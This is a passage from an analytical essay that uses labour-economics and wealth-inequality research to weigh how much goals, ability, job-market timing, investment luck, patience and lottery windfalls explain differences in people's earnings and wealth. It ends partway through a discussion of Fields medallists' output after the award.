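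Even a perfect test would have left part of the problem, which statisticians call restriction of range. A factor can't explain much about a group in which it hardly varies. Height matters a great deal in basketball, but it is a much weaker predictor of who is best among professional players, because nearly all of them are tall.

The effect can be large enough to reverse a comparison between goals and ability. Suppose that variance, a measure of how much people's outcomes differ, is 100 units in the whole population, with 25 due to ability, 9 to goals, and 66 to everything else. A graduate school then admits people whose spread in ability is 30% of the population's and whose spread in goals is 60%. Variance depends on the square of the spread, so ability's contribution falls to 9% of what it was, or 2.25 units, and that of goals falls to 36%, or 3.24 units.

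| Source of differences | Variance in the population | Variance among the students | Share among the students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 25 | 2.3 | 3% |
| Goals | 9 | 3.2 | 5% |
| Everything else | 66 | 66 | 92% |

Ability matters nearly three times as much as goals in the population, but less than goals among the students. One more unit of ability still helps a student as much as it would help anyone else.

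Lubinski and Benbow (2021) conclude that there is no threshold of ability beyond which having more stops making a difference. Many people have wrongly inferred such a threshold from samples like this. Lubinski and Benbow attribute the belief largely to studies whose design could not have detected the benefits of higher ability.

Goals vary less in these samples too, because people who dislike science rarely start a doctorate in it, and those who wanted above all to be rich had probably chosen other careers before the first questionnaire. None of the studies of scientists would include the fund manager from the opening example, even though goals probably affect wealth most through the choice between finance and mathematics. These studies may therefore understate the influence of both goals and ability, by amounts that depend on how admission and self-selection worked.

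A narrow range of ability is useful, though, for testing whether goals explain different outcomes among equally able people, and students in a top graduate programme are closer to equal in ability than most groups. The results from these programmes are fairly consistent. Preferences recorded beforehand predicted who went into industry, who joined a startup at lower pay and, weakly among men, who became a scientific leader. Researchers can't use the same samples to estimate how much goals matter compared with ability among people in general. They would need a sample in which both vary as widely as they do in the population, including people who never considered becoming scientists.

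## How workers sort into occupations across whole economies

National employment records come close to such a sample, since they cover nearly everyone with a job. But they don't record what workers wanted, so economists have to infer it from the jobs people leave and the ones they take instead.

### Ranking employers by where workers go

Sorkin (2018), in *Ranking Firms Using Revealed Preference*, used records from 27 American states between 2000 and 2008 to rank nearly half a million employers. Suppose 60 workers move from firm B to firm A in a year, and 30 move from A to B. If the firms are equally large and make each other's workers the same number of offers, workers evidently prefer A. If B pays more, its jobs must be worse in some other way, and the extra pay is a compensating differential.

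Most pairs of firms never exchange workers, so Sorkin scores all the firms together. To get a firm's score, he multiplies the number of workers it hires from every other firm by the other firm's score, adds up the results, and divides by the number of workers who leave. In the example, A's score is 60 times B's score divided by 30, or twice B's score. PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, uses a similar circular definition, in which a good page is one that good pages link to. Sorkin also adjusts for each firm's size, the number of offers it makes, and layoffs, since laid-off workers did not choose to leave.

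About 43% of direct moves between employers were to lower-paying firms. Sorkin treats only about 40% of these as moves to a firm that workers generally prefer, and attributes the rest to layoffs and personal circumstances. Even so, firms' scores in the workers' ranking had a correlation of only about 0.54 with their pay. The ranking therefore accounts for about 30% of the variance in firms' pay (0.54 squared), and Sorkin classifies the other 70% as compensating differentials. The 70% estimate comes from the 2017 working paper, while the published abstract says "over half".

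The results by sector are plausible. Education, public administration and the arts pay little relative to how attractive workers find them, while mining and construction pay a lot. Firms that paid less did not give faster raises to the people who stayed, so most workers who moved to them were probably not accepting lower pay at first in order to earn more there later. The trade-off Stern found among biologists therefore seems to exist in much of the economy.

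However, Sorkin found that firms accounted for only about 21% of the variance in earnings, so compensating differentials between firms accounted for about 15% of the total variance. Even 15% may be too high, because Lamadon, Lise and colleagues (2025), in *Labor Market Matching, Wages, and Amenities*, cite newer estimates that differences in firms' pay account for 5% to 15% of the variance. Those estimates are not strictly comparable with Sorkin's 21%, which includes part of the effect of highly paid workers tending to work at high-paying firms.

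### Shared goals and different goals

Sorkin's 70% estimate is evidence that people want things other than money, but not that some people want money more than others do. It therefore doesn't measure the share of pay differences that comes from differences in goals. Sorkin assumes that all workers rank firms in the same way, apart from a random personal factor. If this were exactly true, miners could earn more than teachers even though both wanted the same things, because everyone would need extra pay to work in a mine.

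Differences in goals would appear in the random personal factor. Its variance is about twice that of the firms' scores, so personal reasons strongly affect individual moves. But the factor also includes temporary events, such as a quarrel with a manager, which Sorkin cannot separate from lasting tastes.

Lamadon and colleagues dropped the assumption that workers value firms alike. In Swedish records, different types of worker agreed on which firms paid the most but disagreed on which were the best to work for. Differences between workers accounted for most of the variance in wages. Compensating differentials accounted for just under half of the variation in what the same worker would earn at different firms. Their share was 12% for the highest type of worker and more than 65% for the lowest.

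For the highest type of worker, a better-paid job was usually better overall, while for the lowest type, higher pay mostly made up for something unpleasant. This is surprising if we think of giving up pay for pleasant work as a luxury. Low-paid workers may face a wider range of conditions, from safe and quiet jobs to dangerous and exhausting ones, so they may have more to gain by avoiding the worst.

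### Skills, tastes and luck in finding a job

Sorkin studied pay differences between firms, but the number theorist and the fund manager also differ in their skills. Taber and Vejlin (2020), in *Estimation of a Roy/Search/Compensating Differential Model of the Labor Market*, used Danish records from 1985 to 2003 to try to explain the whole variance of wages. Their model adds to the Roy model tastes for particular jobs, learning at work, and search frictions (workers hear about only some of the jobs that would suit them).

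They first chose values for the model that reproduced the main patterns in the data, such as how long people stayed in jobs and how often a move brought a pay cut. They then simulated the careers again, removing one factor at a time. To remove search frictions, for example, they let everyone find their favourite job immediately. To remove tastes, they had workers choose by wage alone among the jobs they would have been willing to accept.

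For each factor, the table gives the share of variance that disappeared when that factor was removed. Several of the shares are calculated from variances Taber and Vejlin report. Overall job value combines the wage with everything else a worker likes or dislikes about the job.

| Factor removed | Share of variance in wages | Share of variance in overall job value |
|---|---|---|
| Skills at the start of working life | 59–82% | 15–35% |
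| Tastes for jobs | 6–7% | 20–53% |
| Search frictions | 4–29% | 6–59% |
| Learning at work | 8% | 6% |

The ranges are wide because the effect of removing a factor depends on which others are still present. Search frictions explain little of the variance in wages when workers also care about things other than pay, because a lucky worker finds a job she likes, which may not pay especially well. If workers cared only about wages, a lucky search would bring high pay, and search frictions would explain much more of the variance.

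Tastes strongly influenced which jobs people took. If workers in the simulation had cared only about wages, about a third of their choices between two jobs would have been different, and average wages would have been about a fifth higher. Yet removing tastes reduced the variance of wages by only 6% or 7%.

These results are compatible, because tastes that cost everyone about the same amount lower average pay without widening the gaps. Suppose five equally skilled people could each earn 100 in a job they dislike. One gives up 20 to work outdoors, another to work near home, and the others to work with children, animals or old books. All five have different goals, but each earns 80.

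The model also gives a direct but rough estimate of how much pay would differ among equally capable workers. After Taber and Vejlin removed measurement error, a worker's wage typically differed from the average by about 38%. With skills, learning and employers' bargaining power equalised, the difference would have been about 9%. Either tastes or search frictions alone could produce most of that remaining gap, so the model can't cleanly separate the effects of goals and luck.

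The estimates for overall job value call for more caution. Taber and Vejlin point out that a choice between two jobs shows which one a worker prefers but not how strongly. To calculate the variance of job value, they had to assume how strong workers' preferences are, and the data can't check those assumptions. Still, tastes plausibly matter much more for how satisfying people's jobs are than for how much they earn.

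None of this explains how someone becomes a hundred times richer than a classmate. Workers in the model cannot save, borrow or choose their hours, and building a fortune usually depends on doing at least one of these. The model also takes skills at the start of working life as given, although people's goals partly determine which skills they acquire.

### How much is settled by the age of 16

*The Career Decisions of Young Men* (Keane and Wolpin, 1997) models an earlier stage of life, using eleven years of data on young American men from a survey that began in 1979. In the model, each man reaches age 16 with certain endowments, including his skill at different kinds of work and how much he values being at school or at home. He then chooses each year between school, work and staying at home, taking into account how the choice will affect his future.

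According to Taber and Vejlin, differences in these endowments accounted for 90% of the variance in lifetime utility, meaning how well the men's lives would go by their own standards, and chance events after age 16 accounted for the other 10%. If this is right, men who were alike at 16 could expect fairly similar lives. They may not have been born with these differences, since families and schools had 16 years to shape them.

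The 90% also doesn't measure how much ability matters, because the endowments mix skills with tastes for school and home life, and lifetime utility is not the same as income. The men were in their twenties when the data ended, so the model projects most of each lifetime. Keane and Wolpin also assumed that all the men had the same tastes for each kind of job. If some had liked office work more than others did, the model would probably have treated part of that liking as skill.

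### Richer parents and better jobs

People with identical goals may choose different jobs because some can better afford low pay. In the model of time and resources, an agent with existing wealth spends less time earning, even if its resource share stays the same. Boar and Lashkari (2021), in *Occupational Choice and the Intergenerational Mobility of Welfare*, looked for a similar effect in American families.

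They used survey answers to score 54 occupations on seven features, including respect at work, variety, chances to learn and freedom from heavy lifting. University teachers, archivists and curators were near the top, while freight handlers and drivers were near the bottom. Among people with the same amount of schooling, those with richer parents tended to have higher-scoring occupations. People whose parents had twice the income were, on average, in occupations that scored about 0.27 points higher, on an index where occupations range from roughly −4 to 4. The relationship is modest, but it appeared in both sexes and at every level of schooling.

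Parents' money could lead children into more interesting work in two ways. It might let them afford to take interesting jobs that pay less, or it might give them contacts and social skills that earn more in interesting occupations. Boar and Lashkari estimated a model that includes both. Most of the relationship between parental wealth and job quality remained when they removed the earnings advantage, but the relationship became too small to distinguish from zero when they instead removed people's preference for good work.

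Boar and Lashkari also calculated how much extra pay people would need to accept an occupation at the 25th percentile of quality instead of one at the 75th. The average was about 10% of earnings for most people but about 25% for the children of rich parents. In the model, rich and poor children have the same tastes on average, so the difference arises because an extra dollar matters less to people who already have plenty. They estimate that social mobility in America is 15% to 35% lower when job quality counts as part of a person's income.

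Unlike a scientist who does not care about money, a curator with rich parents may value it as much as her friend at a bank does. But she has used some of hers to take a job she likes at a lower salary. Her money was a means to an intrinsic goal, as instrumental convergence predicts.

Children of rich parents might still want different things than other children do, though the model assumes they don't. In support of this assumption, Boar and Lashkari found that job features such as variety and respect were about as closely related to job satisfaction among people with high incomes as among those with low incomes. But they compared people by their own incomes, not their parents'. Someone who grew up hearing that work should be fulfilling might value fulfillment more than others do, whatever she now earns.

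Danish evidence points the other way. *Intergenerational Mobility in Welfare* (Khorunzhina, Wedewer and Wu, 2025) adapted Sorkin's method to rank jobs rather than firms, then compared people born in 1980 and 1981 with their parents. A parent who ranked 10 places higher out of 100 for pay had a child who ranked about 1.5 places higher on average. For the overall value of the job, which includes features other than pay, the figure was about 1.1 places, so mobility was 31% higher by this measure.

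Khorunzhina and colleagues also studied people who received an inheritance after a parent died suddenly. Even inheritances larger than a year's normal income did not change the heirs' careers. The researchers conclude that parents' wealth matters mainly through education, since children from richer families more often go to university, and graduates get jobs that are better paid and more pleasant.

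The inheritances test the effect of money more directly than the comparison of American families does, but they do not refute Boar and Lashkari's preferred explanation. Many heirs had already trained for an occupation, and it is hard to switch to a new one at 35. Some had presumably expected to inherit eventually, so the death mostly changed when they received the money. University is also free in Denmark, so students there depend less on their parents to pay for a long education. Family money can probably help people choose work they like, especially when they are young and education is expensive, but the size of the effect outside America is unknown.

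### When a preference is whatever remains unexplained

In most of these models, economists infer workers' preferences rather than measure them. They account for pay, skill and layoffs as well as they can, then attribute the job choices they still can't explain to what workers like. Sorkin acknowledges the concern that this could amount to "labelling a residual", or putting a name to whatever the model leaves unexplained. For example, errors in measuring pay would weaken the correlation between firms' pay and their scores, and so would look like compensating differentials.

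He replies that industry and location account for about 60% of the variation in the non-pay value he estimates, whereas random errors should follow no such pattern. This answers the worry about random error well, but other causes also follow industry and location. A firm in an expensive city may have to pay more because rents are high. If its workers leave for lower-paying firms in cheaper places, the estimates will make the expensive firm look like an unpleasant place to work, although the workers may just want more money left after rent.

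Some of the apparent taste for pleasant work also reflects pay that the data miss. Sorkin's earnings data leave out employers' contributions to health insurance and pensions, so a worker who accepts a lower salary for a generous pension seems to be giving up money. The data also omit hours, so a move from 50 hours a week to 35 would look like a pay cut even if hourly pay rose. At the sector level, Sorkin finds that hours explain about 15% of compensating differentials.

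Workers may also lack information or face discrimination. If a worker does not know that a rival firm pays 20% more, staying in her job reveals nothing about her goals. A woman who leaves a well-paid job because her manager harasses her reveals a preference for not being harassed, but she may care about money as much as the colleagues who stay.

The same problem affects explanations of why children follow their parents into an occupation. A surgeon's son who becomes a surgeon may have grown up admiring the work, or his father may have used his contacts to help him. In *It Runs in the Family*, Almgren, Kramer and Sigurdsson (2024) used data on the skills and personalities of Swedish men to estimate the effect of equal access to occupations. They estimate that it would halve the tendency of sons to follow their fathers and raise earnings mobility by a third. An economist who ignored access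 would therefore mistake much of this pattern for inherited taste or talent.

Economists can also mistake differences in goals for differences in skill. Taber and Vejlin inferred skill largely from wages that stayed high or low as a person changed jobs, without testing anyone's abilities. A worker who keeps earning more because she pushes hard for every promotion would look much like one who is better at the work. Some of the large share of wage variance that they attribute to skill may therefore come from people who were no more able than their colleagues but wanted money more.

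## Ability, timing and luck as other explanations

Test scores from before people start work make it easier to separate skill from the desire for money, because later earnings can't affect the scores. Sweden, Finland and Norway have such scores for most men of certain generations, since their armed forces tested young conscripts.

### Test scores among top earners

Cognitive ability may not explain who earns the most, because the highest earners in a Swedish study did not have the highest test scores. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the scores of about 59,000 men with their average wages over 11 years around the age of 40. Better-paid men had higher scores through most of the wage range. Above about €60,000 a year, average scores levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, roughly the 84th percentile.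 The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men who earned just less than them.

The University of Amsterdam (2023) reports that the researchers suspect luck and family background explain why cognitive ability plateaus among top earners. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a model by Denrell and Liu that shows how luck could cause this. In the model, early success leads to more success (the Matthew effect). People with exceptional skill do well, but they are rare and have little room to improve. Moderately skilled people are much more common, so those who had early luck make up most of the top group.

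But a plateau doesn't show that luck was responsible. Suppose 30 outstanding people and 300 merely good ones have well-paid jobs, and one in ten of them reach the very top by chance. The top group then contains about 3 outstanding people and 30 good ones, so its average ability is about the same as that of the group below. The result would be the same if the top jobs went to the tenth who most wanted money, or to the tenth with the best-connected parents, as long as those traits were unrelated to ability. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know the men's goals and families as well as their scores.

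Goals could even explain the slight fall at the very top, if some of the ablest men preferred medicine or research to the best-paid jobs. Linköping University (2023) reports that differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to their test scores. Many able men evidently worked in occupations that rarely make people rich.

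The plateau may also be specific to the Swedish sample. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) made the same comparison in Finland. The Finnish and Swedish results look similar for the lower 90% of earners, but above that the Finnish scores rise more steeply instead of levelling off. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) quotes the abstract of a later study by Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, which found this pattern among more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. The top 1% of earners scored about one standard deviation higher than median earners, and hardly any of them had very low scores.

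Terviö could not explain why Sweden differed. The two countries may draw the line between wages and investment income differently, which would matter most for high earners, or future high earners in Sweden may have tried less hard on the test. How the men were selected could also matter. According to a passage quoted in Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023), the Swedish study kept only men who joined the labour force between 1991 and 2003 and then worked throughout the 11 years around age 40. Terviö's strictest sample had 336,000 men, although Finland has about half as many people as Sweden.

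Even without a plateau, test scores leave a lot of the variation in earnings unexplained. The average score among the top 1% of Finnish earners was only at about the 80th percentile. Roughly a fifth of the men tested scored higher than that, and nearly all of them earned less than the top 1%.

### Able men who do not run large companies

Earning a high wage may take skills that these tests miss. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer used a broader set of traits in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, a study of 1.3 million Swedish men born between 1951 and 1978. About 26,000 of the men were chief executives at some point between 2004 and 2010. The researchers had each man's height and cognitive score at 18, and a "noncognitive" score that military psychologists gave him after an interview.

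The median chief executive of a large company (one with more than about $1.3 billion in assets) had a higher cognitive score than 83% of men and a higher noncognitive score than 92%. Adams and colleagues combined the three traits into one measure, giving most weight to those that best predicted who became a chief executive. On this measure, the median chief executive scored higher than 95% of men, but his income was higher than that of 99.9% of the population. More than 60,000 men in the sample scored higher than he did.

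Chief executives of large companies earned about 12 times as much as people outside the top professions, and still earned 9.7 times as much after Adams and colleagues adjusted for the three traits. On the logarithmic scale that economists use for pay, the traits accounted for about 10% of the premium. Among chief executives, the traits accounted for about 9% of the variation in pay, and company size for 39%.

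These figures probably understate the importance of ability, because a score on a nine-point scale at age 18 is a rough measure and business skill may develop later. The study also found that chief executives' average traits rose steadily with their pay, with no plateau like the one Keuschnigg and colleagues reported, although both studies used Swedish data.

Adams and colleagues doubt that preferences explain why so few of the 60,000 men ran large companies. About 18,000 of the men had become managers, and 3,610 of these already ran smaller companies. That was about 25 times the number of chief executives of large companies (which implies about 145 of them). For preferences to explain why so few of the 18,000 managers reached the top, nearly all of them would have had to dislike the idea of running a large company.

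This argument is sound, but the small number of jobs would have caused the same result whatever the men wanted. If 18,000 equally able men had all badly wanted one of 145 posts, more than 99% would have failed. Small advantages, connections or chance would have decided who succeeded, and the winners would have become far richer than rivals with the same goals. Goals could still have affected who competed, since two-thirds of the men with better traits were not managers, and many of these were engineers, doctors or teachers.

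The noncognitive score also makes it hard to separate ability from goals. Psychologists gave higher marks to men who showed initiative, persistence and a willingness to take responsibility. An eighteen-year-old who wants to be in charge would presumably do well in such an interview. This score was the best predictor of who became a chief executive, so some of the apparent effect of ability may be due to ambition.

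Ability doesn't explain much of the high pay in finance either. The three traits accounted for 17% of the premium that finance professionals earned over most other workers, compared with 23% to 29% for doctors, lawyers and engineers. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg found in *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart* that relative pay in Swedish finance had risen sharply although its workers had not become more talented. They concluded that finance workers were earning growing rents, meaning pay above what it would take to keep them there. If so, a mathematician who wanted to work at a hedge fund but never got in could earn much less than an equally able one who did.

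### Graduating in a boom

Whether someone gets into finance depends partly on when they look for a job. In *The Making of an Investment Banker*, Oyer (2008) studied the career histories of several thousand people who graduated from Stanford's business school between 1960 and 1995. They were far more likely to start on Wall Street if the stock market had done well while they were studying. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business's *Are Wall Street Careers Just the Luck of the Draw?*, 26% of those who graduated two years before the 1987 crash became investment bankers, compared with 17% of those who graduated two years after it.

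Oyer considered two explanations of what happens next. If investment bankers are "born", some graduates suit the work and others only want the money. Banks can't tell them apart at first, so in booms they hire many unsuitable people, who later leave. If bankers are "made", many graduates could do the job well, and those who get in early acquire skills and contacts that keep them there.

If people become bankers because of traits they already had, those hired in booms should leave sooner than those hired in slumps, but Oyer found no sign that they did. He also found that graduates who started on Wall Street because of a boom were more likely to be working there years later. The students had no control over the market, so there is no obvious reason for boom-year classes to have contained more people who had always wanted to be bankers.

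Oyer estimated that someone who graduates in a boom and goes into investment banking earns $1.5 million to $5 million more over a lifetime, in present value, than the same person would have earned by graduating in a slump and starting in another industry. The range is wide partly because the data are rough. Only about 40% of graduates answered the survey, and they reported their salaries in broad bands that may have left out bonuses.

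This is strong evidence that fixed goals don't fully explain differences in wealth, since the same person with the same goals could have ended up millions of dollars richer or poorer. In the model of time and resources, a boom raises earning ability, *w*, even if the resource share, α, stays the same. But goals may still have mattered for most graduates. If the classes before and after the crash were otherwise alike, the market changed the careers of about 9 in every 100 graduates. Another 17 would have gone into banking either way, and 74 would have done something else either way, perhaps because they had firmer preferences or more suitable skills.

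Oyer thinks the high pay mostly compensates bankers for long hours, travel and risk. In that case, people whose careers depended on the market were nearly indifferent between the two paths, and those who missed the boom lost a lot of income but not much satisfaction. If Böhm and colleagues are right about rents, those people lost both income and satisfaction. Oyer also suggests that bankers stay partly because they get used to a high standard of living, so a good year for the stock market may have changed what some of them wanted.

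Opportunities in science can change just as suddenly. The young scientists mentioned earlier, who were reconsidering academia after the disruptions to American science in 2025, took part in a survey of 916 doctoral students and postdocs in biomedical laboratories (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, *Before the Exodus?*). Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from six months earlier. The share likely to stay in the United States fell by 21 points, and satisfaction with having done a doctorate in science fell by 16.

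If scientists who still love research move to companies and earn more, an economist who sees only their job changes could wrongly conclude that they never cared much about academic science. However, Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026) reports that about a third of respondents who had expected to pursue an academic career no longer did. Differences in how much respondents wanted to be academics may help explain why this third gave up on the idea and the other two-thirds did not. The survey recorded only intentions, and many of those who planned to leave may stay.

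### How equal savers become unequal

Wages alone rarely make one person a hundred times richer than another, but investment returns can, because each year's return multiplies the wealth left from earlier years. Suppose 1,024 identical people start with 100 each and invest all their wealth in each of ten rounds. In each round, a person's wealth rises by 50% or falls by 20%, depending on their own coin toss. The table shows some of the results if each possible outcome occurs exactly as often as expected.

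| Good rounds out of ten | Number of people | Final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5,767 |
| 8 | 45 | 1,640 |
| 5 | 252 | 249 |
| 2 | 45 | 38 |
| 0 | 1 | 11 |

All 1,024 people had the same goals, ability and opportunities, but the luckiest 5% ended up with about 27% of the wealth because gains build on earlier gains. If each good round had added a fixed 50 and each bad round had taken away a fixed 20, the luckiest person would have ended up with 600 and the median person with 250.

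Even so, luck on this scale would seldom explain the gap between the number theorist and the fund manager. In about one in nine random pairs of the 1,024 people, one person would be at least ten times richer than the other, but in only about one in 2,500 would one be at least a hundred times richer. More rounds or bigger swings would make huge gaps more common.

In practice, returns on wealth differ widely between people, and not only by chance. Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth*, used 12 years of Norwegian tax records and found that people's average returns on their net worth had a standard deviation of 22.1%. Borrowing can magnify such differences. If someone has a $100,000 flat with a $90,000 mortgage and the flat's value rises by 5%, their net worth goes up by half. Returns also differed among people who held the same narrow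 type of asset, and wealthier people tended to earn higher returns.

Some people earned higher returns year after year. In the working paper, Fagereng and colleagues attribute 60% of the explained variation in returns to lasting differences between individuals. Even a small lasting difference can matter. Over 40 years, $100 grows to about $326 at 3% a year and to about $1,029 at 6%.

It is less clear what these lasting differences are. Some people may know more about investing, which is a kind of ability, and others may have access to better deals. A willingness to take risks may also bring higher returns, and Fagereng and colleagues found that this partly explained why the very wealthy did better. They also found that children's returns mildly resembled their parents', which could come from shared knowledge, connections or attitudes.

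People's goals affect how much they are exposed to investment luck. A number theorist who spends her salary and has $10,000 in the bank gains $5,000 from a 50% return. A fund manager who has saved $1 million gains $500,000 from the same return. Luck may explain why one fund manager is far richer than another, but the number theorist has little money at stake, partly because she chose to spend her time on mathematics.

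### Is patience a goal?

People also differ in how willing they are to leave money invested. Epper, Fehr and colleagues (2020), in *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality*, measured the patience of middle-aged Danes in experiments with real incentives and matched the results to official wealth records. More patient people ranked higher in the wealth distribution. According to the paper's abstract, the relationship remained large after the researchers controlled for education, income, school grades, parental wealth, attitudes to risk and other differences. They also controlled for earlier wealth and limits on borrowing, which makes it less likely that people seemed patient only because they were rich enough to wait.

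The savings model in the online appendix shows why patience should matter. In it, a person's spending grows each year at a rate of:

(r − ρ)/θ

Here r is the interest rate, ρ is the rate at which the person discounts the future, and θ is how much they dislike uneven spending. If ρ is below r, they spend less now to spend more later.

In a simplified version where θ is 1, a person who lives off savings with no end date spends a fraction ρ of their wealth each year. Suppose two people each start with 100 and earn 4% interest, but ρ is 1% for the first and 7% for the second. After 20 years, the first has about 180 and the second about 55, with no difference in income, skill or luck.

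In this model patience is a preference, so it belongs with goals. Someone who cares as much about her life at 70 as about this year wants something different from someone who mostly cares about this year. But a person may also score as impatient because she gives in to temptation or finds it hard to plan ahead. Those traits limit how well she achieves her goals, so they make her less capable.

One way to distinguish poor self-control from caring less about the future is to offer people a savings account that they can't withdraw from for ten years. Someone who spends too much by her own standards might welcome the restriction, but someone who cares less about the future would refuse it. The experiments measured how people traded money now against money later, so a relationship between those choices and wealth could reflect either kind of impatience.

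Even if patience is part of a person's goals, it doesn't determine what they want the money for. A patient person might save to fund a mathematics institute or to buy a yacht, as instrumental convergence predicts. Two people can therefore end up with different amounts of money even if neither values it for its own sake.

### Comparing the estimates

Nobody has divided the same gap in wealth among all these explanations. The table below gives estimates for each, including two for goals from earlier sections. The percentages refer to different totals, so they can't be added or ranked. For example, skills seem to explain most of the variation in Danish wages but only a tenth of chief executives' extra pay. One reason is that the Danish figure may include ambition, while the figure for chief executives counts only three traits at age 18.

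The effects of luck and ability also depend on a person's goals. A boom in finance makes little difference to someone who would never work in a bank, and a talent for investing does little for someone who saves nothing. In such cases, there is no correct way to split the result into one share for goals and another for luck or ability.

| Explanation | Study | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
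| Ability | Adams and colleagues | 10% | Share of large-company chief executives' pay premium, on a log scale, that three traits at 18 account for |
| Ability | Bratsberg and colleagues | 1 standard deviation | Gap in test scores between the top 1% of earners and median earners |
| Ability | Taber and Vejlin | 59–82% | Fall in the variance of Danish wages if starting skills were equal |
| Timing | Oyer | $1.5–5 million | Extra lifetime pay from graduating in a boom and entering investment banking |
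| Opportunity | Azoulay and colleagues | 22 percentage points | Fall in the share of young scientists likely to stay in academia, from intentions only |
| Lasting differences in returns | Fagereng and colleagues | 60% | Share of the explained variation in investment returns, not in wealth |
| Patience (partly a goal) | Epper and colleagues | Large after controls | Relationship with position in the wealth distribution, not a share of it |
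| Goals | Taber and Vejlin | 6–7% | Fall in the variance of Danish wages if workers chose jobs by pay alone |
| Goals | Stern | 15–20% | Pay that biologists gave up for jobs that allowed publishing |

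## Windfalls, limits to wants and experiments on power

A lottery prize makes someone richer without changing their skills, their wage or, at least at first, their goals. If the number theorist stopped pursuing money because she had enough, other people should also pursue it less after winning a large prize.

### How much lottery winners cut their earnings

Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, studied about 200,000 Swedish lottery players, who won roughly $650 million between them. People who buy more tickets tend to win more and may also differ in how they work, so the researchers compared only players who had the same chance of each prize. One such group was 1,509 people who had each won exactly one fixed prize in December 1990, through a savings account that paid prizes instead of interest. Only chance determined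 which of them won the larger sums. About half of all Swedes held such an account in the late 1980s, which means many of the winners were not keen gamblers.

Players earned about 1.1 kronor less per year before tax for every 100 kronor they won, and the effect lasted more than ten years. A prize of a million kronor (about $140,000) reduced yearly earnings by about 5.5% of the average. It also shortened the working week by 1.3 hours and made winners 2 percentage points less likely to work. Cesarini and colleagues found no sign that winners changed employer or occupation.

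American winners cut back more. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2024) used tax records to compare state lottery winners with people who would win later. The main sample contained 90,731 working-age winners of at least $30,000.

In the model of time and resources, an agent with resource share α reduces its earnings by a fraction 1 − α of any windfall. To compare this with real winners, we have to convert each prize into a yearly income over the rest of the winner's life. We also have to measure earnings after tax, because people who earn less pay less tax. Golosov and colleagues made the Swedish and American estimates comparable in this way. The last row of the table applies the model's formula to their figures.

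| | Sweden | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in yearly household earnings before tax, per 100 won | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Fall in the winner's take-home pay, per 100 of windfall income | 14 | 40 |
| Resource share α that this implies | 0.86 | 0.60 |

As the model predicts, people who become richer earn less, but the reductions are smaller than the model's simplest version implies. In that version, someone with no other wealth who works 40 of their 112 waking hours each week would have an α of about 0.36, and should give up about 64% of a windfall in lower earnings. Cesarini and colleagues estimated an α of 0.87 in a similar model. They assumed that nobody can work more than 1,880 hours a year, a full-time job in Sweden, and the average person in their model already works 1,654.

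A small drop in earnings after a lottery win also doesn't prove that winners care a lot about money. Some employers may not let people work fewer hours, and some winners presumably like their jobs. A number theorist who won the lottery might keep proving theorems at the same salary. Her earnings would then stay the same, as would those of a banker who kept working because he always wanted more money.

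Taxes, pensions and the freedom to choose one's hours differ between Sweden and the United States, and any of these could affect how much people cut back. The gap between the two countries therefore doesn't show that Swedes and Americans want different things.

The model predicts that people who are less interested in money will cut their earnings by more, but neither study surveyed players about their goals. Golosov and colleagues compared households by their income before the win. The top quarter reduced their earnings by 67 cents for each dollar of windfall income, and the bottom quarter by 31 cents. If people had high incomes mainly because they cared more about money, the model would predict the opposite. However, earnings can't fall below zero, so poorer households had less to give up, and they were more likely than richer ones to stop work altogether.

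### Whether winners had enough

Winners who work less may have everything they want, or they may want more free time as well as more things. Their spending helps to show which. For each extra dollar of windfall income, American households earned 52 cents less and spent about 58 cents more. These figures add up to more than a dollar because lower earnings also reduced their taxes by 11 cents. People who already had everything they wanted to buy would not have spent more, so the average winner was not satiated. This isn't surprising, since the median winner gained only about $44,000 after tax.

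Very large prizes would be a better test, but the published averages are hard to interpret. People who won over $1 million reduced their earnings by less than $1 a year for every $100 they won, compared with more than $5.50 for people who won less than $300,000. This difference does not show that the biggest winners were the keenest to go on earning, because people cannot give up more than they earn. Someone who earned $35,000 a year and won $3 million could give up at most $1.17 a year for every $100 won, by stopping work altogether.

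Some winners seem to have used their money to get more pleasant work. American employees with an extra $10,000 a year of windfall income were about 2 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying employer and about 2 points less likely to have moved to a higher-paying one. This fits the theory of compensating differentials, which predicts that people with more money will be more willing to accept lower pay for pleasant work, but the Swedish study found no such moves.

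An extra $100,000 of wealth also made American employees about half a percentage point more likely to start a business that earned them $15,000 a year or less, but had no detectable effect on whether they started a more profitable one. Golosov and colleagues think many of these new business owners wanted the other benefits of self-employment more than the income.

Most winners saved most of the prize and spent it gradually. This suggests they valued money for what it could buy over a lifetime, including time away from work. Few seem to have used the prize to try to build a fortune, though many may have wanted to be rich but lacked a good business idea.

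### Mathematicians after the Fields Medal

A mathematician might also have enough of things other than money. The Fields Medal, the most prestigious award in mathematics, goes to two to four people under about 40 every four years. It comes with only about $15,000 but brings fame and better opportunities to earn money.

Borjas and Doran (2015), in *Prizes and Productivity*, compared Fields medallists with "contenders", a group drawn from the winners of six other major mathematics prizes. The comparison is reasonable because small accidents help decide who gets the medal. Oded Schramm, for example, was just too old for the 2002 medals, and an obituary they quote said he would almost certainly have won if he had been born three weeks and a day later.

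Medallists and contenders published at similar rates until the year of the award. After that, the medallists had fewer papers, citations and students than the contenders. They also began to work on a much wider range of topics, often outside pure mathematics. Borjas and Doran attribute about half of the decline to this change, because papers in an unfamiliar field take longer to write.

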